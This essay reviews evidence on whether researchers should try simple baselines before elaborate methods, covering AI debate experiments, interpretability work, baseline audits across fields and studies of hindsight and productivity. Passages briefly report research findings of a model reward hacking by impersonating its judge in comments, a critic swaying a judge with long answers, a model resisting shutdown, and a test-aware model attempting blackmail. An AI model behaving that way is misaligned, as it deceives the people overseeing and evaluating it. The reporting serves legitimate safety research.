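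The strongest case for continuing the research comes from a training experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge that gave the rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When the same model also learned to play a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from checking the answers directly. The critic also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

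*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with people again, on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

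### Whether anyone stopped

The early checks on debate don't seem to have been quick or to have led anyone to abandon useful work, so debate doesn't count as a wrong stop.

The 2022 studies were not quick checks. Parrish and colleagues estimated an hour of writing per story, so the arguments they released would have taken over 200 hours. Judging those questions in all three conditions, at 90 seconds each, would add roughly 300 more. They also had to recruit and test the writers and judges and build two interfaces. One researcher could have run a rough version in a week, with a few friends as judges, but such a small test would have given little evidence about a difference of two percentage points.

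The researchers also carried on. Samuel Bowman co-wrote both 2022 studies as well as Michael's and Khan's, and Ethan Perez co-wrote the single-turn study and Khan's. Michael and colleagues began their pilots in autumn 2022, around the time the two-turn results came out, and treated the negative results as a reason to change the experiment. There appears to be no public record of anyone giving up on debate because of these results, though a group that did would have had little reason to announce it.

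Debate is therefore evidence that researchers could have stopped too early, since two careful negative results, from people who wanted the method to work, came before positive ones. It is harder to say how much would have been lost by stopping in 2022, partly because it is still unclear how useful debate will be. The training result is encouraging, but it concerns mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Kenton and colleagues consider it an open question whether the benefit carries over to tasks without checkable answers.

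### The Assistant project and the case for exploring without a task

The other case concerns naming a measurable task early, which Google DeepMind's team recommends alongside simple methods. Christina Lu led the "Assistant" project, which ran for a month or two without a clear goal. It began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers arrived at testable questions only after finding the principal component that seemed to capture the character. One was whether holding activations high along that direction would make the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had tried to define such tasks from the beginning.

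Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly for final validation and is wary of focusing on them too much before then. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested illustrates why. Stopping the model from mentioning tests would have been an obvious task, but several steering vectors did that completely without making the model more likely to attempt blackmail. A team optimising for that task could have stopped at any of these vectors and learned little about how the model behaved when it thought a situation was real. Selecting vectors that increased misbehaviour would have been worse, because the researchers would have been selecting for the result they were trying to measure. Supporters of SAEs similarly defend them as tools for discovery, because a task set in advance covers only what people have already thought of.

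Google DeepMind's team replies that the group's early access and research taste justify this way of working, but that many readers have neither. The group can also see private data, such as transcripts from training, where almost any line of enquiry has a good chance of turning up something interesting, so failing fast matters less. The team advises researchers to switch to work with a defined task if they go through several rounds of exploration without confirming anything.

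The team's own experience supports part of this reply. When its researchers read through training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, they had the kind of privileged access that Lindsey's group has, yet they found the work much less productive before they had a goal. But the team also describes a successful project that started without a goal. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, using a simple measure of how much their predictions differed at each token. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. Afterwards, they set themselves the task of making the base model reason better by prompting it to backtrack at the right moments.

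The two exploratory successes are evidence against stopping early when a project has no measurable result. They aren't evidence against trying simple methods first, because PCA and a comparison of predictions are both simple. The evidence is also selective, since neither group reports how many open-ended projects ran for two months and found nothing. The Assistant project did produce a technique that others could use. Carro and colleagues adapted Lu's method of capping activations to give judge models fixed beliefs before a debate. Combining capping with two kinds of prompt worked best, but it was significantly better only than capping alone, and prompts without capping did about as well.

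### Why quick negative results mislead

The debate experiments show three ways in which a quick test can give a negative result for a method that works under better conditions.

A quick check may fail because the models are too weak. Debate did not help Kenton and colleagues' least capable judge, Gemma 7B, even when the article was hidden, but it did help the stronger judges. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the three most capable pairings of critic and judge benefited and the other two did not. One of those two had a judge with only 4 billion parameters, the sort of model a researcher might choose for a quick first test. In both failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to add. The judges also checked the answers much less often once they had a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's objection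 instead of testing it.

A quick check may fail because it was badly executed, and Chan notes in a review of CCS that even simple things are hard to execute well. In Michael and colleagues' debate experiment, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. The researchers thought they might not have worked hard enough on its prompts. Khan and colleagues tuned their prompts, used a newer version of GPT-4 and selected the best of 16 arguments, and debate then clearly beat consultancy. In the 2026 training experiments, the critic learned to write long answers, which swayed the judge, and it won almost every time until the researchers limited its word count. If they had stopped after the preliminary runs, they would have concluded that the critic corrupts the judge.

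A quick test may also use the wrong task. The judges in 2022 could read the story, so they needed less help from a debater. A judge as capable as the debaters needs less help too, as the tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro showed. A test can also be too short. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, much of the critic's benefit appeared only after the model without a critic had learned to exploit the judge, so a test that ended earlier would have missed it.

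A researcher can guard against these errors by including a case in which the method ought to work. Michael and colleagues' human debaters served as an unplanned control of this kind. Human debate beat consultancy in the same set-up, which suggested that the failure with GPT-4 was due to the debater and not to debate itself. However, the whole study took nearly a year. Elasky and colleagues suggest a quicker precaution: first measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge will check what the critic says. These measurements predicted where debate would help in their data, but they had only five pairings and describe the rule as a hypothesis.

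## Audits that run a simple baseline against many published papers

The cases so far are well known partly because their results surprised people, so they can't show how often a simple method matches an elaborate one. Auditors can measure this by choosing papers with a fixed rule, running simple baselines on the same data, and counting how often the baselines do as well. Researchers have run such audits in several fields outside alignment.

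### Thirty-six tasks from leading journals

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model build baselines for 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from open-access articles that presented deep learning methods and appeared in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. They included predicting how well compounds dissolve, what proteins do and which type of neuron produced an electrical recording.

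For each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received the training data, the test inputs without their answers, and a task description. It wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four CPUs, with no GPU, internet access or pretrained models. The researchers ran five separate attempts at each task and scored the predictions against the hidden answers.

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so Ellington and colleagues defined simple baseline strength:

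strength = (baseline score − floor) / (published score − floor)

The floor is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always predicts the average of the training data. If the floor is 0.50, the published model scores 0.90 and the baseline scores 0.88, the baseline's strength is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.95. Strength is 0 when the baseline only matches the floor and 1 when it matches the published model.

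The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published model. The researchers could score the predictions from 157 of the 180 attempts. Ordinary programming errors caused all but one of the 23 failures. Their averages leave out the failures. Counting the failures as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and doesn't change the median.

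The mean is well below the median because six tasks had a strength below 0.5. These included predicting where in a cell a protein ends up and which mutations change a gene's activity. In all six, the model received raw sequences, text descriptions of structures, or atomic coordinates instead of a table of ready-made features. But the baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so a research team could not have predicted from the type of input alone whether a quick baseline would be enough.

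The baselines were not always simple. The prompt asked for a "reasonable" model. Of the 157 scored scripts, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a neural network library. The result is therefore about methods that take little effort, which is how the simple-first norm defines its first step.

Some features of the design may have made the baselines look better than they are. The task descriptions gave the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, and Claude read the description in every attempt. The researchers searched the scripts and found no sign that any had used the score, and knowing it doesn't reveal the test answers. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during training. Ellington and colleagues took the deep learning models' scores from the papers and did not rerun the models. For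 13 tasks, they compared a baseline's result on one split of the data with a single published figure for several splits.

A separate experiment on nine tasks suggests how the check would work earlier in a project. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and all the data, 0.82 without any text from the paper, and 0.62 with the abstract but only a tenth of the training examples. Without training data it fell to 0.17, the only statistically significant drop. The baseline therefore depended mostly on the dataset, which the original researchers had already collected and split into training and test sets. A team starting a new project may have to do that work before it can run a 30-minute check.

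One of the nine tasks was to predict finger forces from recordings of muscle activity. In the main study, the task description told Claude to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and the baseline matched the published method, with a strength of 1.01. In the smaller experiment, Claude didn't get that instruction, and the strength was 0.15. A researcher who didn't know to fit separate models would have concluded that the task needed a much more elaborate method.

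### How the choice of floor changes the score

Dividing one raw score by another can make a useless method look good. In one of the 36 tasks, predicting how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor scored 0.862 and the published model scored 0.973. The trivial predictor therefore reached 89% of the published score, although its strength is zero by definition.

Subtracting a floor doesn't always solve the problem, because a very bad floor can make a weak baseline look good. For the energies of carbon-chain molecules, the trivial predictor's error was 11.2 and the published model's was 0.254. A baseline with an error of 1.0 would have a strength of 0.93, but its error would be about four times the published model's, and a chemist who needs accurate energies might find it useless.

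The same formula applies to CCS, which averaged 71.2% accuracy against 69.2% for PCA. How close PCA seems to come depends on the floor:

| Floor | Calculation | PCA's share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, which divides the raw accuracies | 69.2 / 71.2 | 97% |
| Guessing, 50% | 19.2 / 21.2 | 91% |
| Calibrated zero-shot prompting, 67.2% | 2.0 / 4.0 | 50% |

A floor of 50% makes sense if the question is how close PCA comes to matching CCS's advantage over guessing, since Burns and colleagues' scoring rule kept every probe at or above 50%. The zero-shot floor is more relevant for researchers who could ask the model directly. On the easy datasets where Roger's untrained probes averaged about 75%, even a random direction would score well above 50%.

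A higher floor also makes PCA's share of the gain more sensitive to small differences in accuracy. Another version of the CCS paper gives PCA an accuracy of 70.1%, less than one point higher. That raises PCA's share from 91% to 95% with the 50% floor, but from 50% to about 72% with the zero-shot floor. Someone deciding whether to keep working on the CCS loss would do better to ask whether the one or two points it adds over PCA are worth the effort.

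### Neural recommender systems

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers with new deep learning methods for recommending a short list of items, such as films or articles. When code or data was missing, they asked the researchers for it and waited 30 days. They could reproduce only seven of the 18.

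Their most basic baseline recommended the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbour baselines recommended what similar users chose or items similar to the user's past choices. Two others took a short random walk through the links between users and items. For each baseline, they tried 35 combinations of settings.

Simple baselines often outperformed six of the seven neural methods. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat them by 10–20% but did not consistently beat SLIM, an older linear method that the auditors had tuned carefully. On Netflix ratings, Mult-VAE's top 20 recommendations had a recall of 0.263, where recall measures how many of the items a user chose are on the list. Recommending the most popular items scored 0.078, the best simple baseline 0.220 and SLIM 0.255. With the most popular items as the floor, the best simple baseline has a strength (its share of Mult-VAE's gain over the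 floor) of 0.77, and SLIM has 0.96. A team that doesn't try SLIM may therefore overestimate how much the neural method adds.

One result doesn't fit the formula, which assumes that the published model beats the floor. On Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, a neural method called CMN put the right item in its top five 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items did so 54% of the time. The CMN paper had not included this popularity baseline, which takes almost no work to run.

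Other papers included only weak baselines. Most did not adequately explain how the researchers had tuned them, and in two of the seven, the researchers had used test results to decide when to stop training. A third method, SpectralCF, had a recall 50% higher than the best baseline on the data split that its developers supplied. But the popularity of items in that split's test set was very different from what random sampling would produce. When the auditors made their own random splits, even recommending the most popular items worked better than SpectralCF. A quick baseline run on the supplied split would have made SpectralCF look like a large improvement.

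The auditors also found that nearest-neighbour methods beat NCF, a neural method, on one of its two original datasets, and that SLIM beat it on the other. A number of later papers had used NCF as one of their state-of-the-art baselines, so researchers who improved on it may have spent their time catching up with methods that already existed. The auditors don't say how much time that was.

Six of the seven reproducible methods lost to simple baselines, a failure rate of 86%. Counted against all 18 methods, the rate is 33%, but nobody knows how the other 11 would have done. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the audit and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

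### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists can switch genes off or make them more active, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't run every experiment, so they want to predict the results. Partly for this purpose, several groups have built single-cell foundation models, which are neural networks trained on data from millions of cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these models and two other deep learning models.

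In their first test, the models had to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five different random divisions. The additive baseline simply adds the two separate effects:

predicted activity (A and B) = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

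If a gene's activity is normally 5.0, and is 6.0 with A alone and 5.5 with B alone, the additive baseline predicts 6.5 with both. It uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors. By definition, it can't predict when a pair's joint effect will differ from the sum of their separate effects, so the researchers also tested whether the models could identify such pairs. No model did better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

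They also tested predictions for genes that were not altered in the training data. No deep learning model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average effect of the changes in the training data. Only a linear model that used data from similar experiments on another type of cell consistently beat the others. A team that tried this first would have learned that data on altered genes helps more than data on millions of unaltered cells, which is more useful than knowing only that the larger models fail.

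The papers that introduced three of the models compared them with other methods, but the baselines were too weak, as in the first tests of SAE probes. The linear baseline in one paper appears to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen, and CPA, one of the competing models, was not designed for unseen genes. To avoid testing the models unfairly in turn, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code.

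*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, an October 2025 preprint by other researchers, challenges the audit's conclusion. It compares 13 ways of scoring predictions on 14 datasets and attributes the earlier results largely to measures that do not reliably separate good predictions from bad ones. With better measures, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change baseline and the linear model, and sometimes the additive baseline.

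Whether a model beats a simple baseline also depends on the dataset. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested over 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. Three of the researchers, including Ellington and Cole, also worked on the 36-task audit. On the dataset of gene pairs, their results roughly matched those of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. On a larger dataset, with four cell types and about 2,000 altered genes in each, some models were still no better than simple baselines, but others were much better. The best model used existing knowledge about how genes and proteins interact. In one cell type, it closed 77% of the gap between the performance of predicting the average and the best performance that experimental noise allows.

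One simple part of that method predicted a gene's effect from the effects of the most similar genes. When Cole and colleagues replaced this step with more elaborate ones that required much more computing, the results did not improve. Evaluating only the whole method would not have shown that some complexity was worthwhile in how the model represented genes but not in the prediction step.

Average scores can also hide the cases where elaborate models help. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, measured how much of each individual effect simple baselines could predict. The baselines nearly solved about 40% of cases and did poorly on about 30%. On the cases where baselines did poorly, deep learning models were better at predicting which genes would respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. Easy cases dominate most test sets, so this advantage disappears in the overall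 score.

But newer models still fail on some difficult cases. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) tested changes whose effects were very unlike those in the training data. The models scored between 0.07 and 0.14, while always predicting the average scored 0.07, and each model did worse than a linear method given the same inputs. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". It is too early to say whether a laboratory that abandoned these models because of the 2025 audit would have saved years of work or given up too soon.

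### What the audits leave out

There appears to be no comparable audit of alignment or interpretability papers. The earlier audits that Ellington and colleagues list cover clinical prediction, biology, time series, tabular data and recommender systems. The closest work in interpretability is the SAE research by Kantamneni's and Wu's groups, which used many datasets or concepts but tested a few families of methods and did not check the claims of many separate papers. The 95.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about alignment, especially since every task behind it had known answers and a numerical score. Building a detector of harmful requests fits that description fairly well, but investigating why a model resists being shut down does not.

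All these audits test the matching claim. They don't report how long researchers spent developing the published methods or when they could have run the baseline, so they don't show how many months of work an early baseline would have prevented. The few durations they give are mostly for computing. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that tuning a neural recommender can take days or weeks even on a tiny dataset, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues limited the training of each model to three days.

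Audits also include only projects that ended in a paper. If a team runs a baseline in its first week, finds it good enough and stops, there is usually no paper to audit. Audits therefore miss the clearest successes of trying the simple thing first, as well as the cases where a team was wrong to stop. Published methods may also perform unusually well, because journals prefer large improvements. Simple baselines could therefore match the proposed method more often across all projects than in published ones, but nobody has the data to check.

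Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether a simple baseline matches a model's predictions doesn't assess the model's other contributions, such as interpretability or scientific insight. This limitation matters more in interpretability research, where some people use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly to find concepts they had not thought of. If an SAE revealed such a concept but a linear probe classified the texts just as accurately, the probe would have a simple baseline strength of 1, which would not reflect the SAE's discovery.

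## Why the hours saved are so hard to count

The individual cases show only a little more than the audits do about how long researchers worked. The table covers the four questions about availability, effort, likely result and prevented work for each case.

| Case | Available at the time? | Effort of the check | Likely result of a rough attempt | Work prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS against PCA | Yes, and the original paper included it | A few lines of code, once the contrast pairs existed | PCA slightly behind on average, far behind on one model | No figure |
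| SAEs against linear probes | Yes, from about October 2023 | About 20 person-days for a broad first comparison | Unclear, since weak baselines made SAEs look useful | About half a year for one team, from memory |
| Gemini's resistance to shutdown | Yes, and the team ran it first | "Brief" | Clearer instructions ended the resistance | No figure |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's test awareness | Yes, alongside SAE features | Four pairs of short texts, plus tuning | About as good as SAE features | None, since the researchers used both |
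| Debate in 2022 | Yes, but not as a quick check | Over 500 hours of writing and judging | No benefit, in conditions that didn't suit debate | None, since the researchers carried on |
| Baselines for 36 published tasks | Only once someone had built the dataset | Up to 30 minutes of computing per attempt | A median of 95.5% of the published gain | No figure |

Except in the audited tasks, someone could have tried the simple method at or near the start of the work. The cases differ mostly in what people did with the result. The shutdown study is the only one in which researchers ran the check first, believed the result and stopped. The result for CCS was in the original paper, but other people kept trying to improve the method. The debate researchers took two negative results as a reason to change the experiment.

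The only duration in the last column, Google DeepMind's half a year, is hard to convert into effort. Half a year is about 125 working days, so the loss could be 125 person-days if one person worked on SAEs full-time, or 625 if five people did. Better records would only partly fill the column, because effort saved is the difference between two versions of the same project, and a team can only log the version it carried out.

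### What a check is worth on average

It is still possible to write down what the saving depends on. A team pays for the check on every project. It gains when the idea is no better than the baseline and the check reveals this, and it loses when the check stops a good idea. Per project, in person-days:

expected saving = q·s·W − c − (1 − q)·f·V

- q is the share of ideas that are no better than the baseline.
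- s is the share of those that the check catches.
- W is the work the team would otherwise have done on such a project after the point where the check stops it.
- c is the cost of the check.
- f is the share of good ideas that the check wrongly stops.
- V is the net value of a good project, meaning what its result is worth minus the days it would still have taken.

Suppose a check takes 2 person-days and the rest of the project takes 60. If 30% of ideas are no better than the baseline and the check catches 90% of these, correct stops save 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 16.2 person-days per project, averaged over all projects, or 14.2 after subtracting the time spent on the check. These numbers are invented, but defenders of the norm seem to have similar ones in mind.

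The result depends heavily on W. Few teams would work on a failing idea for 60 days without noticing. If the doomed projects would have ended after 15 days anyway, correct stops save only 0.3 × 0.9 × 15 = 4.05 days, or 2.05 after subtracting the time spent on the check. That is about a seventh of the first figure, though only the assumption about what the team would have done without the check has changed.

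The value lost when the check stops good projects must then be subtracted. If the check wrongly stops 5% of the good ideas, it stops a good project 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% of the time. This cancels the whole gain once a good project's net value exceeds 14.2 / 0.035, or about 406 days, in the first case, and about 59 days in the second. In the second case, the norm therefore does harm on average if a typical good result is worth more than about twice the 60 days it takes to produce. This condition is fairly easy to meet in research, where a few projects matter far more than the rest.

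The time a check takes matters too. A 20-person-day comparison, as broad as the first SAE study, would lose 3.8 days per project in the first case, even with no wrong stops. The same comparison would save 142 days on a programme of 600 person-days. Thorough checks therefore make more sense for a whole line of research than for a single project.

The formula gives the value of running a check, but the norm only affects teams that would otherwise have skipped it. If 60% of teams would have run the check anyway, requiring it saves on average 40% of 14.2 days, or about 5.7 days.

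### Ordering work by how fast it can reveal failure

Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* makes the most careful argument for putting such checks first. Steinhardt used to do the parts of a project from easiest to hardest, and often finished the easy parts before hitting an obstacle that forced a new plan. Going from hardest to easiest can also waste time, because a hard part may take weeks. Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever can reveal failure fastest.

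Suppose a part of the project takes time T and succeeds with probability p, and that if it fails, the failure is equally likely to come to light at any moment of the work. The chance that no failure has appeared by time t is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. At time T this chance has to equal p, so

λ = ln(1/p) / T

The team should do the parts in order of failure rate per hour (λ), highest first. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard task takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. λ is 0.21 for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should come first, by a small margin.

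The order reverses if we assume instead that a failure only shows when a task is finished. Doing the easy task first then saves 4 hours 10% of the time, or 24 minutes on average, while doing the hard one first saves 30 minutes 60% of the time, or 18 minutes. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice.

A simple check usually reveals failure so much faster than the rest of the project that the choice of assumption doesn't matter. In the invented example, the check has a 27% chance of correctly ending the project within 2 days, a failure rate of 0.157 per day. The remaining 60 days have a 30% chance of failure, a rate of 0.006 per day. The check therefore reveals failure about 26 times as fast.

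Steinhardt's rule does not always put the simplest comparison first, though. If the PCA comparison had taken half a day and had a 10% chance of ending work on CCS, while the planted-word test had taken three days and had a 60% chance, the rates would be 0.21 and 0.31 per day. The planted-word test should then come first, even though the PCA comparison is simpler and takes a sixth of the time.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

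- Every part has to succeed for the project to succeed. Steinhardt admits that the goal is often vaguer than this, and that researchers are really asking how interesting a problem they can solve.
- The parts are roughly independent. Steinhardt says they usually aren't, and that when any of three parts of an experimental set-up is wrong, the method may simply not work. A quick test of one part can then fail because of another, which is one way a wrong stop happens.
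- The researcher can estimate p and T. Steinhardt calls the example probabilities "completely made up" and sorts real ones into rough buckets. Times are easier. With practice, Steinhardt's estimates were off by about 30% on average, though a few were off by much more.
- A failure is real when it appears. The rate has no term for a good idea that looks bad.

Steinhardt deals with the last problem by requiring a solid argument that an approach is doomed before ruling it out. Losing motivation after a few failed attempts is not enough. Steinhardt also recommends measuring a ceiling, an upper bound on how well any method could do, along with the baseline. Someone who compared CCS only with PCA would have seen little reason to continue, but adding the probe trained with labels would have shown more than 12 points still to gain.

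Steinhardt expects that sorting tasks by failure rate "should improve efficiency by a factor of 2-3". The essay gives no data for that estimate, and its reasoning about the order of tasks could be right even if the gain were much smaller.

### Stopped projects leave no paper

The shares q and f describe all the projects a team starts, and nobody publishes that list. Steinhardt is less keen than most people on publishing negative results, because readers learn so little about an approach from a single failed attempt. Steinhardt thinks negative results that explain why something failed are already publishable. This is reasonable for readers, but it leaves out the projects that a baseline ended in the first week.

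A norm of trying the simple thing first can look useless when it works, because the projects it stops don't become papers. With the numbers from the example, 60 of 200 projects are doomed, and the check stops 54 of them and misses 6. It also wrongly stops 7 of the 140 good projects and lets 133 through. If the 139 survivors all become papers, an auditor will find that a simple baseline matches only 6 of them, or 4%, and may conclude that baselines are rarely worth running. If nobody had run the check and all 200 projects had become papers, the auditor would have found 60 matches, or 30%. If few teams try strong baselines before publishing, one would expect high match rates like those in the audit of recommender systems.

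An outside observer can't tell the 54 correct stops from the 7 wrong ones, and the teams themselves mostly can't either, because a team that has dropped an idea has no reason to find out whether it would have worked. The example sets f at 5%, but it could as easily be 10%, which would halve the thresholds to about 203 and 29 days. Debate research gives some idea of the cases f might include, but only because the researchers did not stop.

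### Hindsight makes the check look more obvious

Nearly all claims about what a check would have shown come from people who already know what happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, tested how much this matters. Participants read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group received only the passage, while the other four groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one.

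People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons across the passages, people rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

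The outcome participants were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those told that the British won rated the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks as the most relevant in the passage, while those told that the Gurkas won rated it much less relevant. Readers may have reinterpreted the PCA result in the original CCS paper in a similar way, seeing it first as good news about truth directions and later as an obvious warning.

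The evidence for the original experiment is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's collection of replications, reports that a 2021 study with 890 people confirmed the effect and found it moderately large, at 0.60 standard deviations, but that studies in 2024 and 2025 did not confirm it. The 2021 researchers also repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific findings, which is closer to the present question. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that this replication also succeeded, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40.

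People may be able to correct for hindsight bias when asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59%. When the same people were later asked to judge as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Retrospectives on research projects seldom include such an exercise.

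If hindsight raised someone's estimate of q by Fischhoff's average, from 30% to about 41%, the calculated saving would rise from 14.2 days to about 20. Fischhoff notes that some of the change may be justified, because the outcome of one case is a good reason to revise expectations about similar ones. Researchers who knew the history of CCS were right to expect a simple rival to its successor, ICM. That history is a reason to run the check now, but it doesn't affect how foreseeable the result was in 2022.

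Stories can also become tidier as people retell them. The published summary of Nanda's talk describes simple steering of Claude Sonnet as "more effective than complex methods", a stronger claim than Anthropic's own report makes.

### People misjudge the time they saved

Someone has to estimate W, the work a team would have done without the check. The best evidence on such estimates comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and the task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

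The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The programmers were much better at estimating how long tasks actually took. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. To test the programmers' time logs, the researchers calculated the slowdown on one set of tasks from both the logs and the length of the screen recordings, and got 24% and 25%. The programmers went wrong in comparing the time they spent with the time they would have spent otherwise, and estimating effort saved requires the same comparison. They had also done many similar tasks both ways, whereas a researcher whose quick check ended a project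 has no second version of the project to compare it with.

The trial was about AI tools, so the bias may differ in size or even direction for simple checks. Some of the programmers found working with AI less effortful, which might have made it feel faster, and abandoning a project after two days may not have the same effect. The result is a reason to distrust anyone's recollection of months saved, including Steinhardt's and Google DeepMind's, but we can't tell from it how to adjust the figure.

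The trial also had a list of tasks made before the work began, which research teams generally lack, so Becker and colleagues could count the unfinished ones. The programmers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard, and never got to another 13.

METR's second trial shows how participants' choices can distort such measurements. In February, METR (2026) reported on this trial, which had 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. Those who had taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and newcomers were 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the tasks with the largest savings were probably missing. A lab that compared projects with and without a baseline check would have the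 same problem if researchers held back the projects they were most attached to.

Logs have become less reliable too. Some programmers in the second trial found it hard to report how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. An alignment researcher running several agents would have the same trouble counting person-days.

The amount of work a person can do in a day is also changing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned AI models to participants who were all trying to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of human work to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but if both the check and the rest of the project in the example went 1.8 times as fast, the saving would shrink from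 14.2 days to 7.9. Wrongly stopping good projects would then cancel the saving once a good project's net value exceeded 225 days, down from 406. The threshold falls because a faster team saves less time by stopping early, while a good result that it misses is worth as much as before.

### Failed work leaves something behind

The days spent on a failed project are rarely a complete loss, though the formula counts them as one. Google DeepMind's work on SAEs, for example, produced a collection of them that later studies relied on. Steinhardt makes the related point that it is hard to decide when to write a script that speeds up later work, because a tool written early helps for longer, while one written later fits the need better.

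If a third of the days on a failed project produce something the team uses again, the saving in the example falls from 14.2 days to 8.8 for a 60-day project, and from 2.05 days to 0.7 for a 15-day one. Nobody has measured this share for alignment research, and it must vary a great deal. Three months of tuning a loss function may leave almost nothing, while the same time spent building datasets may leave a resource that other groups use for years.

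Google DeepMind's attempt to use CCS shows how hard it is to count the time lost to a failed project. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote that the method "seemed exciting to us and we were keen to apply it". The project failed at its original goal but produced the planted-word test and a proof about the CCS loss. Whether to count the time as lost depends on whether they would have found those things in a week by looking for them directly, and nobody can know that now.

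### Freed time may go to something less valuable

A saved day is worth a full day only if the researcher spends it as well as an average one. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made what they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR attributes the difference to people spending time on tasks that have become quick to do but matter less, such as building an interactive data dashboard that a project could manage without. These are self-reports, with the problems already described, and the difference between the two answers is more informative than either answer alone.

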